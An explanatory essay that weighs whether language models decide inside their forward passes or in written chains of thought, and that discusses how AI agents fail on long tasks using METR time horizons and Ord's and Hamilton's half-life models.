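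Incorrect responses normally contained twice as many of these words as correct ones. Harder problems could explain this, since they lead to both more errors and more hesitation. But using one of these words also makes another more likely. When the researchers inserted one "wait" into responses that had none, the probability of another "wait" rose about a hundredfold over the next 20 tokens. In this model, much of what looks like weighing options may be repetition.

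That conclusion may not extend to larger models. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probe also detected a large change in the model's internal answer. The 1.5-billion-weight model learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's chains, so it may have learned to write the words without the internal changes that go with them.

*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with its thinking stage skipped. The researchers filled the space where the model normally reasons with a sentence saying that it had finished thinking, then let it write a solution. With a limit of 700 tokens on AMC 2023, an American mathematics competition, the model scored 51.3% without thinking and 28.9% with thinking. On two sets of formal theorem-proving problems, it did as well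 without thinking and used 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens.

This is weaker evidence for the pass view than it first appears, because Ma and colleagues removed the search but kept another written chain, the step-by-step solution. A formal proof is itself a long series of written steps, which may be why skipping the thinking did so little harm on proof problems. The 700-token limit also put thinking at a disadvantage, since it often cut the model off mid-search. With no limit and only one attempt at each problem, thinking gave better results on the other mathematics and coding tests.

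A moderate amount of written reasoning can work better than either none or a full chain. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. On one such test, Qwen3-32B scored 0.728 when limited to 1,000 thinking tokens, higher than when it chose its own length. Extra text can therefore reduce accuracy, perhaps because it leads the model away from a sound early judgement.

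On hard mathematics, however, accuracy fell sharply when He and colleagues erased the chain, which suggests that the deciding happens in the written chain. So a chain can be much longer than necessary and still contain steps that the model needs.

### Models that loop or pass on vectors

Some experimental models make it difficult to say where a pass ends and a chain begins. Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a looped transformer with 3.5 billion weights. It has two layers at the start, four in the middle and two at the end, and it can run the middle four as many times as the user chooses. With 32 loops, each token goes through:

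2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers

Simple tasks stopped benefiting after a few loops, while school mathematics continued to improve for longer.

In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced a method called Coconut, which takes the network's final state at the end of each pass, a long list of numbers called a vector, and uses it as the next input instead of picking a token. With GPT-2, a small model, Coconut got 97% correct on a logic task that required searching among many possible paths, compared with 77.5% for a written chain. On school mathematics, Coconut got 34% and the written chain got 43%.

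Vectors probably help in the logic task because they can represent several paths at once, whereas a word usually commits the model to one. Later methods, such as CODI (2025), have improved on Coconut. CODI trains a model so that its internal state resembles the one it would have had after writing a chain. In a model of GPT-2's size, it performed about as well as written chains on school mathematics.

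A written chain feeds results from the late layers back to the early layers and commits the model to particular words. Coconut feeds results back without committing the model to words, so it fits the broader form of the chain view, in which the steps need not be words.

### How deep in the layers each token settles

In an ordinary model, researchers can also measure how much of a pass each token needs. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, converted the internal state after every layer into probabilities for the next token, as if the network had stopped there. They compared these with the final probabilities, using a measure of the distance between two distributions p and q:

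JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

H is entropy, and the distance is zero when the distributions are identical. A token "settles" at the first layer where the distance is 0.5 or less. The researchers call a token that settles in about the last 15% of layers a deep-thinking token. In a 36-layer model, that means the last six layers.

Words such as "and" and "is" often settled in early layers, while numbers after "+" or "=" settled in late ones. Entropy measures how certain the model is at the end, not how many layers it needed to get there. A model may need most of its layers to work out that 47 × 6 is 282 and still end up certain of it, which gives the token low entropy.

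Across eight model variants and four sets of hard problems, the share of deep-thinking tokens had an average correlation of 0.687 with accuracy. The average for the number of tokens was −0.594, so longer responses tended to be less accurate. These correlations overstate the relationships because the researchers sorted the responses into five groups and calculated each correlation from only five points. Still, the share of deep-thinking tokens in the first 50 tokens was enough to pick out promising attempts. When this share was used to discard half the attempts early, GPT-OSS-120B scored 94.7% on AIME 2025 with about half the usual computation, compared with 92.7% when it finished every attempt and took a majority vote.

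This supports the pass view to the extent that the work inside each pass matters more than the amount of text. But the tokens that settle late include the intermediate results that a chain needs. In one response, the answer "13" settled in late layers when the model first wrote it and in earlier layers when the model repeated it. This is only one example, but it is what we would expect if later passes don't have to work out a result again once it is written down.

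The method assumes that every layer represents words in the same way as the last one, but the workspace study found that this assumption often produces unreadable results in earlier layers. Some tokens that appear to settle late may have settled earlier in a form that the method can't detect.

### Which tasks favour which view

The view that the deciding happens inside the passes fits best when the answer depends mainly on recall or a quick judgement, as with anachronisms, social behaviour and most MMLU questions. When each step needs the result of the one before, the written chain is the better fit, as in logical deduction, competition mathematics and, at least for DeepSeek-R1, graduate-level science. Which view fits also depends on the model, since larger models can settle more questions before they write anything. Tool use probably belongs with the quick judgements, but the evidence comes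 from two small models and from steering that continued throughout the chain.

Cox and colleagues changed the text and the internal state in separate experiments. A single experiment that set the two against each other would better distinguish the views. The version below is only a proposal.

A model multiplies 47 by 86 in one run and 47 by 87 in another. The correct answers are 4,042 and 4,089. It writes the partial products 3,760 and 282 in the first run, and 3,760 and 329 in the second. Researchers save this text, along with the model's internal state just before each chain begins. They then combine the state from one run with the text from the other and ask for the total. They also block the model's attention to the original question so it can't start again.

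| Saved state | Partial products in the text | Answer if the state decides | Answer if the text decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 × 86 | 3,760 and 329 | 4,042 | 4,089 |
| 47 × 87 | 3,760 and 282 | 4,089 | 4,042 |

The researchers would also need to ask the model for an answer from the saved state alone, with no chain. If the model can't give one, it needs the chain to reach an answer. If it can, and its answer still follows the state when the text disagrees, the passes had determined the answer before the chain began. The altered chains about anachronisms suggest that, on easy questions, the model would often have an answer before it writes anything but abandon it when the text points to a different one.

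## Do low-level details still matter over hours?

When a model answers one question, it can matter whether the answer formed in the network's internal state or in the written chain of thought. Over a job that takes hours, this may hardly matter. Newell thought the same was true of people. In a passage that Anderson quotes, he wrote that as a system gets more time, "the solutions it finds will reflect whatever knowledge it has". An observer then finds it harder to tell how the system reached a solution, and can describe the system by its goals and knowledge alone.

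Suppose two accountants each spend a day finding out why a company's books don't balance. One works down the columns, and the other starts with the largest payments. By evening, both have found the same duplicated invoice. You couldn't tell from their reports who used which method, or that one of them misread a 7 as a 1 and noticed when the totals disagreed. Their knowledge of accounting explains the result. If the misread digit had led one of them to the wrong invoice, the explanation would have to include that mistake.

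Whether long agent episodes resemble Newell's rational band therefore depends on what happens to small errors. The links in the table below are inferred from Newell's claim, not taken from a published scheme.

| What happens to small errors | Success on longer tasks | Describing the agent by goals and knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| They wash out | Depends on what the task requires, not on its length | Works well |
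| The agent corrects them | Falls slowly with length | Works if the agent's knowledge includes how to check its work |
| They accumulate | Falls quickly with length | Predicts success on tasks where the agent fails |

### Anderson's reply about people

Anderson thought Newell had underestimated the importance of small details, and in 2002 he examined three claims about learning. The decomposition thesis is that what a student learns in a 100-hour course consists of many small pieces, each learned in brief events. The relevance thesis is that teachers can improve the outcome of the course by paying attention to those events. The modelling thesis is that computer models of the mind, such as ACT-R, can connect the two time scales.

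The evidence is strongest at about ten seconds, the length of a unit task. Anderson's group built tutoring programs for mathematics and programming, using about 500 rules for a typical course. One algebra rule is to solve an equation by graphing both sides and finding where the lines cross. Each program matches a student's steps to rules, estimates which rules the student has mastered, and sets problems that exercise the others. Students learned more slowly when they got the same feedback in larger, later portions. Precise feedback and well-chosen problems together produced gains comparable to the best reported for private human tutors.

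Anderson and Scott Douglass used eye movements, which occur over hundreds of milliseconds, to decide when an algebra tutor should prompt students. Students had been leaving about 40% of the tutor's messages unread. In the new version, students heard "Read the help message" if they made an error and then ignored the error message for ten seconds. Another prompt suggested using the formula if they made an error without looking at it. With these prompts, students reached the same level 20% faster. Anderson acknowledges that they may have benefited simply from reading more messages. But they also kept looking at the formula over the four days of the study, while students without the prompts looked at it less and less.

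At ten milliseconds, the details concern how fast a fact comes to mind. In ACT-R, this depends on the fact's activation, A:

retrieval time = F × e^(−A)

F is a constant, usually less than a second. Practising a fact n times adds about ½ ln n to its activation, so retrieval time is proportional to 1/√n, and four times as much practice halves it.

Such fluency seems to help with harder mathematics. In Haverty's experiment, children practised either the 17 or the 19 times table and then looked for patterns in sequences such as 38, 57, 76. They solved 37% of the problems that used the table they had practised and 21% of the others. But Haverty varied the practice as a whole, and nobody had yet used ten-millisecond differences in a student's responses to decide what that student should practise next.

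Anderson judged the evidence for the three theses as follows.

| Time scale | Decomposition | Relevance | Modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tasks, about 10 seconds | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Single actions, hundreds of milliseconds | Supported | Supported | Open |
| Memory processes, about 10 milliseconds | Supported | Open | Open |

Even when a long activity consists entirely of short events, the shortest ones may not help much to explain or improve it. This partly supports Newell. But small details can matter when people repeat them thousands of times. Anderson describes a study of telephone operators that compared workstations by how the operators' individual actions fitted around the system's delays. The study's surprising predictions proved correct and saved the telephone company millions of dollars.

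### METR's time horizon

METR produces the most widely used measurements of AI agents on long tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the agent is expected to complete in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a human expert needs. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon might finish an eight-hour task in an hour or two.

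Most of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Skilled professionals attempt them under much the same conditions as the agents, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. It normally runs an agent six times on each task, fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

The parts of each task must also depend on one another. METR counts solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the problems could be divided among 1,000 people. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. Such tasks are a good test of Newell's claim because an early error can affect everything that follows.

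Time horizons have grown quickly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives about four minutes for GPT-4. In August 2025, METR reported 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later.

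METR published its latest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

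The growth is easier to measure than the horizons themselves. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few hard tasks. METR (2026) had already increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but still considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks.

The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the tasks in the expanded set, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that handling such problems in different ways changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But if all the human times were off by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours.

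### Ord's half-life model

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation of why agents fail more often on longer tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its success rate then falls exponentially, like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample:

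chance of success = 0.5^(task length ÷ half-life)

The half-life is the 50% time horizon. For an agent with a horizon of eight hours, the model predicts:

16-hour task: 0.5² = 25%

1-hour task: 0.5^(1/8) ≈ 92%

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. A person who needs 99% reliability could give this agent only tasks of up to about seven minutes.

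A constant failure rate would arise if a long task consisted of many steps and a failure at any one of them ruined the whole attempt. The agent would get no worse as it worked, but it would be bad at recovering from mistakes. This would be a problem for the comparison with Newell's rational band, because an agent could have the right goal and know how to do every step, yet still be likely to fail through a single slip.

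Ord used data from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper in which Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon. His curve fitted roughly as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. It also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes, about a quarter of its 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the ratio was generally about a fifth, so the prediction was somewhat too high.

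People's results fitted the model less well. Their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate on those was above 20%. This may be because people are better at correcting their mistakes, but Ord points out that the sample mixed people of different abilities, which would also make the success rate fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

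### A falling failure rate

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in February 2026 after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton used a curve with one more adjustable number, k:

chance of success = 0.5^((task length ÷ 50% horizon)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in the original model. If k is more than 1, the rate rises with the length of the task, as it does for a machine that wears out. If k is less than 1, the rate falls. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model, usually around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

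The table below applies these values to an agent and a group of people, all with a 50% horizon of eight hours. The percentages are calculated from the formula, not measured directly.

| Task length | Constant rate (k = 1) | Agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 32 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

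If people and agents had the same horizon, people would do better on very long tasks and worse on short ones. Later models have improved because their failure rate fell at all task lengths, while k stayed about the same.

The estimates for individual models are less certain. A participant in the forum discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* thought that Claude 4.5's success rate already fell about as gradually as people's as tasks got longer. Ord also expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a value of k closer to that of humans, but Hamilton's estimate was close to those for other agents.

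The curve is least reliable at very high success rates. With k at 0.6, an agent with an eight-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 25 seconds, compared with seven minutes under a constant failure rate. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long, but the existing data aren't enough to tell which is right.

Hamilton's result is evidence about whether agents drift in long runs. An agent's history can grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the agent might lose track of its goal or forget a decision it made at the start. If drift were the main cause of failure, the failure rate should rise on longer tasks and k should be more than 1, but no model in the analysis had a k above 1.

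This evidence against drift is indirect, because the curve compares short tasks with long ones, not the start of a run with its end. Some agents may still drift, particularly in runs that last for days. To measure drift directly, researchers would have to find the step where each run went wrong.

### Tasks that always fail

A falling failure rate doesn't prove that agents correct their errors, because Ord's point about mixed abilities also applies to tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. Each kind has a constant failure rate. The agent fails 27% of one-hour tasks. Most attempts at hard tasks fail early, so the successes on longer tasks come mainly from easy ones. Between eight and 16 hours, the overall failure rate is only about 4% an hour, even though the agent never corrects an error.

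METR's repeated runs suggest that differences between tasks are large. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. Only on the remaining third did it sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. If every task had been an independent coin toss, six runs would all have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks:

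2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.03

Repeated attempts are therefore less useful than a 50% success rate suggests. With independent coin tosses, two attempts would produce at least one success on 75% of tasks. If GPT-5's chance was 50% on the mixed third, two attempts would produce one on only about 58%:

1/3 + (1/3 × 0.75) ≈ 0.58

For the two-thirds of tasks with consistent results, a description by goals and knowledge could work well. The many small differences between runs didn't change the result, either because they cancelled out or because GPT-5 corrected them. The tasks it always failed may have required something it didn't know or couldn't do. A fixed limit of the network or harness could also cause consistent failure, so these failures don't all have to come from missing knowledge.

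The third of tasks with mixed results is a problem for Newell's view. All the runs started with the same model, instructions and tools, so the agent's initial goals and knowledge can't explain why one run succeeded and another failed. The agent may have discovered something useful in one run that it missed in another, but the two runs first diverged because of something smaller, such as the random selection of one token over another. For these tasks, low-level details still affected the outcome after work that would have taken a person hours.

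Nguyen and Fithian also found that human time is a poor measure of difficulty for tasks that take a person between about two and 30 minutes. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose over that range. Under a half-life model, an agent with a half-life of 30 minutes should succeed on 95% of two-minute tasks but only 50% of 30-minute tasks. So a task that takes a person longer doesn't necessarily give an agent more chances to fail.

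### How much the harness matters

A time horizon measures a model and its harness together. For each model, METR tries out its set-up on a small group of tasks, chooses a harness such as ReAct, Claude Code or Codex, and makes changes if the agent fails for irrelevant reasons. It then tests the agent on a larger group of tasks and checks that the agent had enough tokens to finish. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but the horizons don't show how much better or worse the same model would do with another harness.

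Comparing harnesses would be a good test of Newell's claim, as long as each gave the model the same knowledge. When researchers removed the skill library from Voyager, the Minecraft agent, they took away knowledge, so Newell would expect its performance to change. Suppose instead that two harnesses save the same facts, but one puts them at the beginning of every prompt and the other at the end. If the model finished long tasks much more often with one of them, a description by goals and knowledge would leave out something important.

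If METR corrects a harness that cuts off a test result or misreads a command, the published horizon no longer reflects that fault. Users who build their own harnesses may not notice such faults until an agent fails, so processing details may matter more in ordinary use than in METR's results.

### Work without a clear test

METR's original tasks have clear criteria for success, and a program can score the results. Errors in such tasks are often easier to correct, because an agent can run its code and see that something is wrong. Agents did much worse on the less structured, "messier" tasks that Kwa and colleagues looked at.

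The November 2026 update added tasks that require more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent can't check such work by running a test, so it may build on a poor early decision for hours without any sign of the mistake. The models may also have done badly because they lacked the necessary knowledge, and these results don't distinguish the two explanations.

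*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark results with data on real work inside AI companies. At 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from a general index of AI ability, and some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible.

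Part of this gap would not surprise Newell. METR compares its horizons to what a new employee or an outside contractor could do, because the people in its tests also start without background knowledge. An experienced engineer knows why a colleague wrote a strange piece of code and which customer depends on it. If an agent fails because nobody told it these things, that missing knowledge explains the failure. If it read them in the first hour but lost track of them by the fifth, the explanation must also include how its model and harness handle a long history.
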